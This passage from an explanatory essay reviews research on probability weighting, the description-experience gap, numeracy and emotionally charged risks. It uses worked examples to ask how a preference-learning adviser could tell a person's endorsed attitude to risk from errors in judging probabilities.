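The tables give more direct evidence of confusion. In 12% of riskless tasks, participants filled in the table as if at least one option were risky. In those tasks they chose the "sure amount" 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they recognised that there was no risk. People also seem to approach the two kinds of task differently. In the experiment with the reminder and the original layout, 82% said they had made calculations for the riskless tasks, compared with 48% for the gambles.

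Calculation errors didn't favour the "sure amount" either. People tended somewhat to avoid options that required a calculation, even though most of their calculations were right. In one set of riskless tasks, 93% chose the better option when only the worse one required a calculation, compared with 84% when only the better one did. This suggests they distrusted their own arithmetic. That distrust is a mistake when the arithmetic is right, but we can infer little from it about their attitude to a real gamble.

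Bernheim and colleagues also tested Oprea's explanation that practice errors are a sign of low effort. If people who make little effort use a shortcut that favours caution, those who made practice errors should take the sure amount more often. They took it slightly less often, 75% of the time compared with 81% for those who made none. Oprea had found stronger patterns among people who made practice errors, but those people were naming prices. Careless answers push prices towards an inverse-S and choices towards an even split, so carelessness fits both results, while a shared shortcut fits the choices less well.

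These experiments weaken the claim that riskless errors explain people's caution, but they don't show that people endorse that caution. Bernheim and colleagues treat failing a test as grounds for setting a choice aside, but they don't take passing as proof that a choice is sound. Risk may also cause errors of its own, so some people who price mirrors perfectly may still make mistakes with gambles. Oprea cites a study by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa in which people bid too much for an object of uncertain value. When the value was certain but the problem was otherwise the same, the rate of overbidding fell by 20 percentage points.

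### What can a mirror show about one person?

The person who pays $13 for the 5% ticket might price its mirror at $5. That price would indicate that they can work out an average from five boxes out of 100, so the extra $8 probably doesn't come from failing to combine the share with the prize. They could still misjudge how rarely a 5% chance comes up, because pricing the mirror doesn't require them to imagine losing 19 times in 20.

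If the person prices the mirror at $13, the learner should first ask what they think it could pay. Someone who answers "$100 or nothing" has priced a gamble, and the learner has found out nothing new about their errors. Someone who says it always pays the same amount but still offers $13 has made a clear mistake, and may be making it with the ticket too.

A hypothetical example shows how much this question adds. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between a person who endorses the $13 and one who would endorse only $5. Suppose also that 20% of the endorsing group overprice the mirror, mostly because they take it for a gamble, compared with 60% of the mistaken group. If the person overprices the mirror, the chance that they endorse the $13 falls to 25%. The ticket is then worth $7 on average, so the adviser should still buy it at $6. Now suppose the learner counts only people who know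 that the mirror is riskless, and that 5% of the endorsing group and 50% of the mistaken group still overprice it. The chance of endorsement after an overpriced mirror is then about 9% and the ticket is worth about $5.70 on average, so the adviser should decline.

A person's answer to a single riskless choice depends a lot on chance. Even with reminders and a layout like Oprea's, people got 27% of the riskless choices wrong, and many of those errors didn't follow any pattern. When Bernheim and colleagues compared single gambles with their riskless versions, the correlation between getting the riskless choice right and choosing the higher expected value in the gamble was 0.15. It fell to 0.08 when people filled in the tables first. Oprea's correlation of 0.62 is much higher partly because Oprea compared averages over many prices, which cancels out some of the noise.

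With several mirrors at small and large shares, a learner could fit one curve to the person's mirror prices and another to their gamble prices. Suppose the slope in log-odds is 0.65 for gambles and 0.85 for mirrors. If the person makes the same errors in both, dividing 0.65 by 0.85 gives a risk function with a slope of 0.76 and an endorsed price of about $9.50 for the 5% ticket. This estimate is sensitive to noise in the mirror prices. The endorsed price would be about $7.20 with a mirror slope of 0.75 and about $11.80 with a mirror slope of 0.95. In all three cases, the adviser should buy the ticket at $6 and decline it at $12, but at $9 the decision would depend on which slope is right.

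## What do described and experienced probabilities reveal?

A person can price a mirror correctly without any feel for how rarely a 5% chance comes up. Watching some draws before naming a price is one way to get that feel. Psychologists have run experiments like this for more than twenty years and found that people who learn the odds by watching outcomes often choose quite differently from people who read them. This difference is called the description-experience gap.

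The gap between choices based on described and experienced probabilities should help a preference learner, because a stable risk function r would give a 5% chance the same weight however the person found out about it. But watching outcomes can change what people know about the odds as well as the format in which they know it.

### Reading about a gamble and trying it out

In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev asked people to choose repeatedly between two unlabelled buttons on a screen. One always paid $3. The other paid $4 with an 80% chance and otherwise nothing. People could learn this only from the payouts, and 63% of them chose the riskier button. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same two options to people in 1979, only 20% chose the riskier one.

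Barron and Erev's participants also chose many times, so repetition might have caused the difference. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), ruled this out with a method that most later experiments have copied. Half of their 100 students read descriptions of the options. The other half could press each option's button as often as they liked, for free, and see an outcome drawn at random each time. When they felt ready, they made a single choice for real money.

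The table shows how many students chose the option with a rare event, meaning one with a probability of 20% or less. The amounts are in points worth two cents each.

| Option with the rare event | Alternative | Rare event | Chosen from description | Chosen from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
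| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less. They passed up the long shots and accepted the small risk of a large loss. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every row except the fourth. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the fourfold pattern reverses when people learn the odds by sampling.

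### How large is the gap?

Later experiments found a smaller difference. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points when measured by how often people chose as if a rare event had too little weight, and 13.4 points when measured by how often their choices departed from the predictions of prospect theory.

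The average combines types of choice with very different gaps. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, but only about 7.5 when they chose between two gambles. One likely reason is that two gambles often both contain a rare event, so underweighting both events makes little difference to which gamble looks better. When one option was a sure amount, the gap also grew as the event became rarer. Paying people according to their choices had no detectable effect.

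The gap between responses to described and experienced odds should be near its largest for the 5% ticket, because pricing it means comparing a rare win with a sure amount. If the person in the running example pays $13 after reading the odds, a learner could expect them to pay much less after sampling the ticket with a few button presses. How much the learner can infer from that drop about the person's attitude to risk depends on the outcomes the person saw.

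### What people see in seven draws

People don't press the buttons many times. The students in Hertwig and colleagues' study made a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each option. In Wulff and colleagues' larger data set, the median was 14 draws when one option was a sure amount.

Someone who draws seven times from a ticket with a 5% chance of winning has a 70% chance (0.95^7) of seeing no win. After twenty draws, the chance of having seen no win is still 36%. It takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

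Suppose two people treat the frequency in their sample as the true probability. One weights probabilities linearly, while the other has the inverse-S curve from the running example, with α = 0.65, and would pay $13.00 if told the odds.

| Wins in seven draws | How often this happens | Price with linear weighting | Price with inverse-S weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 26% | $14.30 | $21.40 |
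| 2 | 4% | $28.60 | $31.40 |
| Average over all possible samples | | $5.00 | $6.90 |

The person with linear weighting prices the ticket correctly on average, but would buy it at the bargain price of $3 only 30% of the time. A researcher who counted choices would conclude that this person underweights a 5% chance, when they turned the ticket down only because they hadn't seen it win.

The other person's average price falls from $13.00 to $6.90 even though their curve hasn't changed. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, explain how this happens. An inverse-S curve rises steeply from zero and then flattens, so the average of the weights for 0%, 14% and 29% is well below the weight for 5%, the average frequency. The same averaging makes large probabilities seem to receive more weight than they do. Pooling the choices of many people who each saw a different small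 sample can therefore make an inverse-S curve look straight or even reversed.

In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability. Of the 25 students who could sample a 10% chance of 32 points, 18 never saw the 32. People chose the option containing a rare win 23% of the time when the win turned up less often than expected, compared with 58% when it turned up at least as often as expected. Wulff and colleagues found that people missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of problems, and that the frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of problems.

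Small samples distort judgement outside the laboratory too. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes a seizure in about one child in 14,000. A parent who reads this figure may worry more than a doctor who has never seen a case. But a doctor would need to vaccinate about 9,700 children to have a 50% chance of seeing one.

A learner that observes choices from experience therefore needs a record of the experience and information about what the person concluded from it, because the frequency in a sample can differ from the perceived probability π. Someone who sees no wins in seven draws, but knows a win is possible, need not conclude the chance is zero. If they began by thinking every probability equally likely, their best estimate would be one in nine, or 11%. They might then pay $11 for the ticket while weighting probabilities linearly.

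### When the sample matches the odds

If small samples were the only cause, the gap would disappear whenever people saw the right frequencies. Wulff and colleagues looked at choices in which the frequency a person saw was within a tenth of the true probability (9% to 11% for a true probability of 10%). Six problems had enough of these choices to analyse, and the gap remained in five.

Other researchers have required people to take large samples, often 100 draws, or arranged the draws to match the odds. The average gap in these experiments was still about 15 points, with a range of 3.5 to 26. Most experiments in this field offer a sure amount as one of the options, so it is fair to compare this average with the 20-point gap for such choices. By that comparison, small samples explain some of the gap, but much of it remains.

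Even when the outcomes a person samples match the true odds, the person may not act on the whole sample. Wulff and colleagues found that later draws predicted people's choices better than earlier ones, but only when people chose when to stop. When the experimenter set the number of draws, the order made no difference. Memory limits would have affected both groups, so a better explanation may be that people stop right after seeing something that settles their choice.

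Aydogan and Gao avoided most of these problems by showing people the full contents of each urn. They gave 88 students choices based on urns containing 20 balls, each marked with an amount of money. About half of the students read what was in each urn. The others drew every ball, one at a time without putting any back, so the frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities exactly.

Before this, Aydogan and Gao had measured how much each student valued different amounts of money, using a method that works whatever the student's probability weighting. They could then pair each gamble with a sure amount that the student would value equally if the student weighted probabilities linearly. A student who took the gamble was overweighting its chance of success, and a student who took the sure amount was underweighting it.

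The students who read the odds showed the usual pattern. Those who drew the balls showed a weaker version of it, not the reversal suggested by the early experiments. Their choices showed neither overweighting nor underweighting at 5%, but still suggested underweighting at 80%, 90% and 95%. In the two-parameter curve from the first section, the slope was 0.43 for students who read the odds and 0.61 for those who drew the balls. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample was small and the data are also consistent with no difference.

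Applying these fitted curves to $100 prizes, with linear utility, shows where the two groups differ:

| Chance of $100 | After reading the odds | After drawing every ball |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10.30 | $5.20 |
| 50% | $28.90 | $24.90 |
| 95% | $59.10 | $66.70 |

The samplers' price for the 5% ticket is almost exactly its expected value because two effects happen to cancel out. Their curve was still flat, which raises the price of a gamble with a small chance of winning, and it was also low, which reduces the price. At 50% only the low elevation has an effect, and the samplers would pay half the gamble's expected value. A learner that tested only the 5% ticket would wrongly conclude that sampling had straightened the curve.

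### Memory, ambiguity and the form of the odds

The samplers had to remember the balls or take notes, so they may have been less sure of the odds than the readers. In a doctoral thesis, the economist Orestis Kopsacheilis describes an experiment that separates memory from three other possible causes of the gap: biased samples, ambiguity about the odds, and how the odds are represented.

The experiment had 198 participants, who valued gambles on decks of coloured cards. One group read the share of each colour as a percentage. A second group turned over all 40 cards, knew that they had seen the whole deck, and could look at a record of the cards while choosing. This gave them the same information as the first group in another form. The third group had no record. The fourth had the record, but nobody told them that they had seen the whole deck. The fifth saw only 18 of the cards.

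The overall gap was about nine percentage points, close to the average that Wulff and colleagues report, and biased samples were its main cause. Showing people too few of the rare cards was the only change between groups that had a clear effect on choices by itself. The first two groups had almost identical inverse-S curves. Not telling people that the deck was complete lowered the curve slightly, and taking away the record lowered it somewhat more. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

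All the groups that saw a complete deck still had inverse-S curves. When people saw too few rare cards, the curve looked nearly straight, but only because this underexposure roughly offset their tendency to overweight rare events. Kopsacheilis proposes that people overweight rare events after both description and experience, but less strongly after experience. Aydogan and Gao's results fit this fairly well.

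The second group is the most informative for a preference learner. These people could count the cards on the screen, so an odd reaction to percentages can't explain why their curve bent as much as the readers' did. This gives some support for a stable attitude. But the curve would also bend if people had only a vague sense of what two cards in 40 are worth, or if they failed to combine that share with the prize. People made errors of the second kind with Oprea's riskless mirrors, where they could see all the boxes.

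Removing the record lowered the weight on rare wins, which is harder to reconcile with the noise account. Under that account, if people remembered the cards only vaguely, their estimates should have moved further towards the middle, raising the price of long shots. People may have forgotten some of the winning cards, or they may have become more cautious because they were unsure of the odds.

Ordinary sampling leaves people unsure of the exact probability, because no finite number of draws can reveal it. The effect of this ambiguity seems to vary. Aydogan and Gao cite work by Mohammed Abdellaoui, Olivier L'Haridon and Corina Paraschiv in which people were more pessimistic about sampled odds than described ones and overweighted small chances less. They also cite experiments by Andreas Glöckner and colleagues and by David Kellen and colleagues in which sampling produced a stronger inverse-S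 than description. Wulff and colleagues counted 12 analyses in which people underweighted rare events after sampling and 14 in which they overweighted them. A few others fell in between or were inconclusive.

Some of this disagreement comes from the kinds of choice problems researchers used. When Wulff and colleagues fitted curves to the pooled choices from samples, they found roughly linear weighting for choices between a gamble and a sure amount, and inverse-S weighting for choices between two gambles. A person's risk function shouldn't change shape because the alternative is another gamble. The difference suggests that people use different methods for the two kinds of problem, or that a single weighting curve describes choices from samples poorly.

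Someone who dislikes ambiguity may stand by that dislike after reflection. But an adviser that knows the chance is 5% should use that number, as it would with someone who distrusts stated odds. So a learner that estimates r from sampled choices has to remove the effect of ambiguity first, or it will mistake caution about unknown odds for caution about known ones.

### Seeing the number and the draws together

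An adviser can use both formats, stating that the chance is 5% and letting the person watch many simulated draws. Wulff and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer of this approach, known as simulated experience. People with little knowledge of statistics made accurate inferences about probabilities after watching simulated outcomes one by one, and many preferred this to other formats. This result is more useful here than one about choices would be, because it concerns what people believe about the odds and so bears on π without involving r.

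There is less evidence about choices, and most of it comes from people who chose repeatedly and saw the results. Aydogan and Gao report that when Erev and colleagues gave people feedback as well as descriptions, 14 well-known patterns of choice differed from those seen with descriptions alone. Aydogan and Gao also cite an experiment by Eyal Ert and Ernan Haruvy in which people's choices moved towards risk neutrality as they gained experience. Repetition may have contributed to both results, because someone who makes the same bet many times can rely on gains and losses evening out, while someone buying a single ticket can't.

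If an adviser simulates a 5% ticket with 100 independent draws, about a quarter of people would see fewer than three wins or more than seven. The adviser could instead shuffle a deck of 100 cards with exactly five winners and let the person turn over every card. A running record would spare the person from having to remember the results, and stating the odds would remove any ambiguity. Kopsacheilis's second group saw something close to this, but without the stated percentage, and still had an inverse-S curve, so an adviser shouldn't expect a good simulation to straighten everyone's curve.

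If the person's price falls after such a simulation, there are at least three possible explanations. They may have learned how rare a 5% chance is. They may have started to think about a hundred tickets instead of one, which lowers the price per ticket even for someone who fully endorses the inverse-S. Or the long runs of losing cards may have discouraged them. Whether that discouragement belongs in the endorsed price depends on whether it is part of what they would get from the ticket. This question is more pressing when the outcomes themselves arouse strong feelings.

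The adviser can deal with the second explanation by making clear that only one ticket is for sale. It can test the first by asking, before and after the simulation, how many wins the person would expect from 20 tickets. Someone who acts as if 5% were 13% might say two or three at first, and one after watching the cards. If they say one both times, the simulation has probably changed something other than their perception of the odds. The test is imperfect because people can calculate 5% of 20 without a feel for how rarely a win comes up.

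### Which format shows the person's attitude?

Suppose someone pays $13 for a ticket after reading "5%" and $8 after turning over all 100 cards, with the odds stated and one ticket for sale both times. The learner can attribute the $5 difference to misperceived odds and the remaining $3 above expected value to risk attitude only if people perceive the odds correctly after seeing the cards. The learner needs a separate reason to believe that they do.

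Some researchers trust choices from experience more than choices from description. *The Exploring Mind*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, argues that psychology's reliance on described problems since the 1970s has contributed to a "lopsided view of people as irrational beings". Wulff and colleagues found that a median of 55% of choices from description maximised expected value. After sampling, people chose the option with the higher average in their own sample 66% of the time if they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% if they had missed one.

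Part of this difference arises because small samples exaggerate how far apart two options are, which makes choosing easier. Wulff and colleagues found that the typical difference was about twice as large in the samples as in the descriptions. But a smaller advantage for experience, 69% compared with 63%, remained when the samples matched the true odds. *Sample decisions with description and experience* reports two laboratory studies that also found an advantage for experience. People who chose from samples were more sensitive to how strong the evidence was that one option was better, and their choices had higher expected payoffs than those of people who chose from stated probabilities.

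These results show that experience brings choices closer to maximising average winnings, but not that people want to maximise them. An adviser that trusted experience because it has this effect would be assuming from the start that r is a straight line.

People can also choose from samples without applying any attitude to probability. Wulff and colleagues describe a rule in which a person averages the outcomes seen from each option and picks the option with the higher average. Someone who follows this rule doesn't estimate any probabilities, so r can't affect their choice. They might want to give extra weight to a small chance of a large prize and still choose as if they didn't, because averaging was the easiest way to handle a stream of numbers. For such a person, the $13 could be closer to the endorsed price than the $8.

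Describing a probability gives everyone the same exact number, but the experiments on noise give good reason to doubt that people use it accurately. The case for experience is strongest when the person has seen a complete and unbiased set of outcomes, can still consult it, knows that it is complete, and has not simply averaged it. Few experiments meet the first three conditions, and the last is hard to check from choices alone.

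Aydogan and Gao's results show that the endorsed price can depend heavily on these assumptions. If drawing every ball gave people an accurate perception of the odds and left r unchanged, then the readers' perception had a slope of 0.43/0.61, or about 0.70. Applying the same correction to someone with a slope of 0.65 and neutral elevation, who pays about $12.90 for the ticket, raises the slope to 0.92 and lowers the endorsed price to about $6.20. If the gap between the two groups was only chance, no correction is needed and the endorsed price could still be $12.90. The adviser would buy the ticket at $6 in either case, though by a narrow margin in the first. At $12, the decision would depend on which explanation is true.

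## What do differences in numeracy show?

Besides comparing one person's choices across formats, a preference learner can compare people with different skills. If the weighting curve bends because people have trouble with numbers, it should bend less in those who are good with them. Psychologists call this skill numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. A numeracy test takes only a few minutes, so an adviser could give one to the person who pays $13 for the 5% ticket, but it is harder to decide what the score implies about the extra $8.

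### How do psychologists measure numeracy?

For years, most researchers measured numeracy with an 11-item scale that Lipkus and two colleagues published in 2001. One item asks how many people out of 1,000 would get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10%. In *Measuring Risk Literacy*, Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012) gave the scale to 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students, who averaged 9.7 out of 11.

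Cokely and colleagues therefore developed the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four harder questions. The same people answered an average of 1.6 correctly. In one question, half of a town's 1,000 inhabitants belong to a choir; 100 men are in the choir and 300 are not. Test-takers must work out the probability that a randomly chosen man is in the choir, which is 25% because 100 of the town's 400 men are members.

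Numeracy overlaps with general cognitive ability but isn't the same thing. Berlin scores correlated 0.53 with a test of abstract reasoning and 0.56 with a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, so each shares less than a third of its variance with the Berlin test. Berlin scores also predicted how well people understood everyday risks, such as those in weather forecasts and medical screening. The standardised coefficient was 0.34 and fell only to 0.31 after Cokely and colleagues controlled for abstract reasoning.

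Someone who answers the choir question correctly can calculate with probabilities, but may still have only a vague sense of how small 5% is. Schley and Peters (2014), in *Assessing "Economic Value"*, came closer to measuring that sense by asking people to mark where numbers such as 6, 230 and 780 belong on a line from 0 to 1,000. Less numerate people valued money differently both with and without risk, and how precisely people marked the line helped to explain why. Attitudes to risk can't explain the difference found without risk. But these studies tested how large an amount such as $100 seems, which affects the utility curve more directly than the weighting curve.

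### A steeper curve for numerate people?

If poor number sense causes the flat middle of the curve, more numerate people should have steeper curves. Suppose two people have no special attitude to risk, and their perceived probabilities have slopes of 0.5 and 0.9 in log-odds. The less numerate person then treats 5% as 18.7% and pays $18.70 for the ticket, while the more numerate person treats it as 6.6% and pays $6.60. Raising the chance from 50% to 55% is worth about $2.50 to the first person and $4.50 to the second. Their curves need not differ in elevation, because trouble telling probabilities apart doesn't by itself make someone pessimistic or optimistic about all of them.

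Several studies support the prediction about slope. *Barth, Patalano Co-Author Paper on How Numeracy Affects Risky Decision Making* (Wills, 2016) describes research in which people with higher numeracy scores distorted both probabilities and amounts of money less. The ability to tell at a glance which of two sets has more objects made no detectable difference, so skill with written numbers may matter more than a raw sense of quantity.

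Choi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Probability Weighting and Cognitive Ability*, found a similar pattern for general cognitive ability. People with lower scores responded less to differences between mid-range probabilities and too strongly to differences near 0% and 100%. In a second experiment, the researchers varied each person's time limit, and people whose thinking suffered more under time pressure showed the same pattern. Differences in schooling can't easily explain an effect of time limits on the same person, although hurried people may also answer more carelessly.

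The evidence on elevation fits the prediction less well. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2018) compared native-born South Koreans with North Korean refugees, a group with an unusually wide range of cognitive ability. Ability was related to optimism about chances as well as to insensitivity. The link with insensitivity was stronger among people with lower ability, as we would expect if extra skill stops helping once someone understands the numbers well enough.

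### Numerate people can show more of the pattern

The relationship can reverse when people choose between gambles instead of pricing them. In *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019) presented 346 Americans online with the hypothetical choices that Kahneman and Tversky used in 1979. In one pair of problems, people chose first between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Someone who takes the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000 shows the common ratio effect.

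This switch was more common among numerate people. The table shows how often people produced this and five other patterns that prospect theory attributes to probability weighting.

| Correct answers on the Berlin test | People | Switched in the $3,000 and $4,000 problems | Average for all six weighting patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 27% | 38% |
| 1 | 99 | 41% | 47% |
| 2 | 75 | 44% | 51% |
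| 3 | 34 | 44% | 52% |
| 4 | 8 | 75% | 73% |

The top group has only eight people, so its figures could easily be far off. But the average rises even without that group, and in a separate sample of 199 people, the most numerate again violated expected utility most often.

Less numerate people seem to have followed a simpler rule of avoiding the worst outcome or making it as unlikely as possible. Someone using this rule takes the sure $3,000, and then takes the 25% chance because it leaves a 75% chance of nothing instead of 80%. These two choices are consistent with expected utility only because the person ignored the size of the prizes. A learner that fitted a curve to them could find straight weighting with moderately curved utility, such as u(x) = x^0.7, and wrongly infer that the person understood the odds accurately. It could detect this mistake by raising the larger prize to $40,000.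 The fitted curve predicts that the person would then take the 80% chance, but someone who looked only at the worst outcome would still take the sure $3,000.

Random answers don't explain the result well, because the least numerate group clearly favoured one option in 13 of the 16 problems and took about as long as everyone else to respond. Millroth and colleagues suggest that people may avoid gambles they don't feel able to evaluate. That would look like pessimism and so lower the fitted curve, even though it comes from difficulty with numbers. An adviser that can evaluate the gamble has no more reason to copy this caution than to copy a shrunken estimate of the odds.

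A survey with real payments also gives little support to the idea that numerate people have straighter curves. Dimmock and colleagues measured probability weighting in about 2,700 American adults and found that people with a stronger inverse-S tended to have slightly better numerical reasoning and slightly more education. They also tended to hold less diversified investments. The link with diversification was similar among people who made no errors on the numerical questions, which is partly why Dimmock and colleagues call the curve a preference.

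The layout of their questions may have contributed to the correlation. For example, people first chose between a sure $8 and a gamble that paid $42 with a 5% chance and $6 otherwise, worth $7.80 on average. The sure amount then rose to $9 or fell to $7, depending on the answer, and moved once more. Someone answering at random would therefore end up close to the expected value on average, and would seem to have almost no inverse-S. If less numerate people answered more carelessly, this would have made their curves look straighter. On a list running from zero to the full prize, like Oprea's, it would have made them look more curved.

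### Does improving the skill change the curve?

Experiments that change people's numeracy could show whether numeracy causes the difference in slope. In *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) trained people online in six sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. Some practised estimating sums or differences, using either written numbers or clouds of dots. A control group practised remembering the positions of squares on a grid. The analysis covered 321 people who completed the training.

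People who had practised with numbers or dots answered about 3.9 of seven numeracy questions correctly, compared with 3.4 in the control group. They also judged risks more consistently. It is inconsistent, for example, to think a burglary is more likely in the next year than in the next five years, because the five years include the first one. By one measure, inconsistency was 33% after number training and 42% in the control group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but scoring the same answers another way gave a significant difference.

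This is evidence that better numeracy makes beliefs about probability more coherent, and those beliefs partly determine the perceived probability π. But the training did not make people better at placing numbers on a line, the skill most relevant to having a vague sense of 5%. Chesney and colleagues also did not measure weighting curves, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a trained person would pay less for the ticket.

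Changing how probabilities are presented is quicker than changing a person's numeracy. Millroth and colleagues cite an earlier pricing experiment by two of them that presented probabilities as proportions (such as 0.05), frequencies out of 100 (5 in 100) or frequencies out of 10,000 (500 in 10,000). The format changed how people responded to both probabilities and prizes, and its effect depended on their numeracy.

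A simple correlation between numeracy and slope is hard to interpret because less numerate people may be poorer or have less schooling, and either could give them a different attitude to risk. Changing 5 in 100 to 500 in 10,000 is more informative because wealth and schooling stay the same. Suppose the slope for less numerate people falls from 0.65 to 0.50 with the larger numbers, while the slope for numerate people stays at 0.85. That fall is hard to explain as an attitude. The gap between 0.65 and 0.85 with the smaller numbers could still reflect attitude, number skill or both.

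The format of the probabilities could affect the shape of the curve even if everyone reads it easily. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2018), in *When Payoffs Look Like Probabilities*, point out that percentages have a minimum and a maximum, while amounts of money have no upper limit. Typical experiments therefore can't separate people's responses to chance itself from their responses to numbers on a bounded scale. If the scale causes the curve to bend, numerate people could show the same bend without any special attitude to risk.

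Across the wider literature, differences between groups and formats look small. Imai and colleagues found that sensitivity to probability was 0.04 lower in general-population samples than in university samples, with an interval from 0.12 lower to 0.04 higher. Sensitivity was 0.03 higher in studies with visual aids, with an interval that also includes zero. For comparison, it was 0.17 lower in studies that used lists of sure amounts than in those that used single choices. However, being at university is only a rough indicator of numeracy. Imai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ryan Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider in which the insensitivity disappeared when people saw sample outcomes alongside full descriptions of the gambles. If that holds generally, an adviser might correct someone's insensitivity to probability without teaching them any mathematics.

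### Better perception or a learned rule?

Numerate people may have straighter curves because they calculate, not because they have a better sense of how rarely a 5% chance comes up.

*Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses* gives some support to this explanation. Numeracy had no significant correlation with how much people would pay to avoid risk, but more numerate people relied more on the difference in expected value between the options, with correlations of 0.27 for gains and 0.23 for losses.

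Two groups could give different average prices just because more people in one group calculate the expected value. Suppose everyone perceives 5% correctly and would, after some thought, endorse paying $13 for the ticket. In the less numerate group, 20% of people calculate the expected value and answer $5, while the rest say $13. In the more numerate group, 60% calculate. The average prices are $11.40 and $8.20, so the more numerate group seems to have a straighter curve. A learner that treated this difference as misperception would correct people who had made no mistake. Only the people who calculated, perhaps because the question looked like a maths problem, would have given answers that didn't reflect what they wanted.

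Researchers can hide this possibility by defining good decisions by their expected value. *Attentional dynamics of evidence accumulation explain why more numerate people make better decisions under risk* reports that, among 80 people, those who were more numerate chose the option with the higher expected value more often. That choice is sure to be better only if their risk function r is linear.

Noise is another possible explanation. Less numerate people may answer less consistently, and noisy prices can flatten a fitted curve even when the typical answer is correct. Numeracy may also change how much moods affect people. Traczyk (2015) hypothesised that feelings unrelated to a gamble distort the weighting curve only in less numerate people. To separate these explanations from better perception, a learner would need repeated answers, a record of whether people calculated, and a direct test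 of how large the probability seems to them.

### What can one person's score tell an adviser?

Suppose less numerate people have an average slope of 0.5 and numerate people an average of 0.9. A learner might assume that the numerate group shows the endorsed weighting and multiply every less numerate person's slope by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. For someone with a slope of 0.5, this gives an endorsed price of $6.60 for the 5% ticket. For a less numerate person with a slope of 0.65, who pays about $12.90, the same multiplication gives a slope of 1.17 and a price of $3.10. The adviser would then refuse to buy the ticket at $4, which is less than its expected value, for someone who had shown a liking for long shots. This person may perceive probabilities better than most of the group or may have a stronger attitude to risk, and the learner can't tell which from the group average.

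A numeracy score is better used as one piece of evidence about the person. Suppose the learner starts with even odds that the person endorses the $13 price or is mistaken and would endorse only $5, and that 70% of mistaken people have low numeracy, compared with 40% of those who endorse their price. A low score then raises the chance of a mistake to 64%, and a high score lowers it to 33%. The ticket is worth about $7.90 on average to a person with a low score and $10.30 to a person with a high one. The score would therefore change the adviser's decision only at prices between those two values. At $6 the adviser should buy whatever the score, and at $12 the adviser should decline.

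A person with low numeracy can also have a real attitude to risk. People don't need skill with fractions to want to avoid ending up with nothing or to enjoy a small chance of a large prize. If the price stays at $13 after the adviser states the odds in several ways and does the arithmetic, the low numeracy score becomes a weaker reason to correct the price.

An inverse-S that persists in numerate people is some of the better evidence for endorsement. They can work out that the ticket pays $5 on average, so inability to calculate can't explain the extra $8. The evidence is stronger if they did the calculation before naming a price, because many people who can do it don't.

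But numeracy doesn't protect people from every inconsistency. In *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, most people chose a certain deal over a risky one when the deals were described as jobs gained, and the risky one when they were described as jobs lost. More numerate people showed this pattern more strongly. Few people would defend letting the wording decide their choice, so a learner can't assume that numerate people endorse everything they choose. They may attend closely to the numbers in front of them without noticing that they would have chosen differently under another description.

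## What changes when outcomes arouse strong feelings?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from gambles for money. People also take risks with their health, their comfort and their holidays, which psychologists call affect-rich outcomes because they usually stir stronger feelings than a modest sum does. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered view of it. If so, a preference learner that estimated someone's weighting curve from money gambles could give them bad medical advice. It would also have to decide whether a feeling distorts the person's judgment of the risk or is one of the things at stake.

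### A kiss, a shock and fifty dollars

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed that the weighting curve bends more when an outcome arouses strong feelings. On their account, people react sharply when such an outcome becomes possible or stops being certain, but respond little to changes in probability between those extremes.

In one experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they could have either for certain, 35% preferred the kiss. When each came with only a 1% chance, 70% did. If a 1% chance has the same weight whatever the prize, lowering both chances from 100% to 1% should not change which prize people prefer. In another experiment, people said how much they would pay to avoid the risk of a painful electric shock or a $20 penalty. The median price to avoid the shock rose only from $7 at a 1% chance to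 $10 at a 99% chance, while the price to avoid the penalty rose from $1 to $18.

The kiss result did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people, and 51% preferred the kiss when it was certain, compared with 47% when it had a 1% chance. That difference is tiny but statistically significant, and its direction is opposite to the original result. If the two groups in the original experiment were equal in size, the result rested on 14 people out of 20 compared with 7 out of 20. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists *Many Labs 2* as the only replication of *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, and as a failed one.

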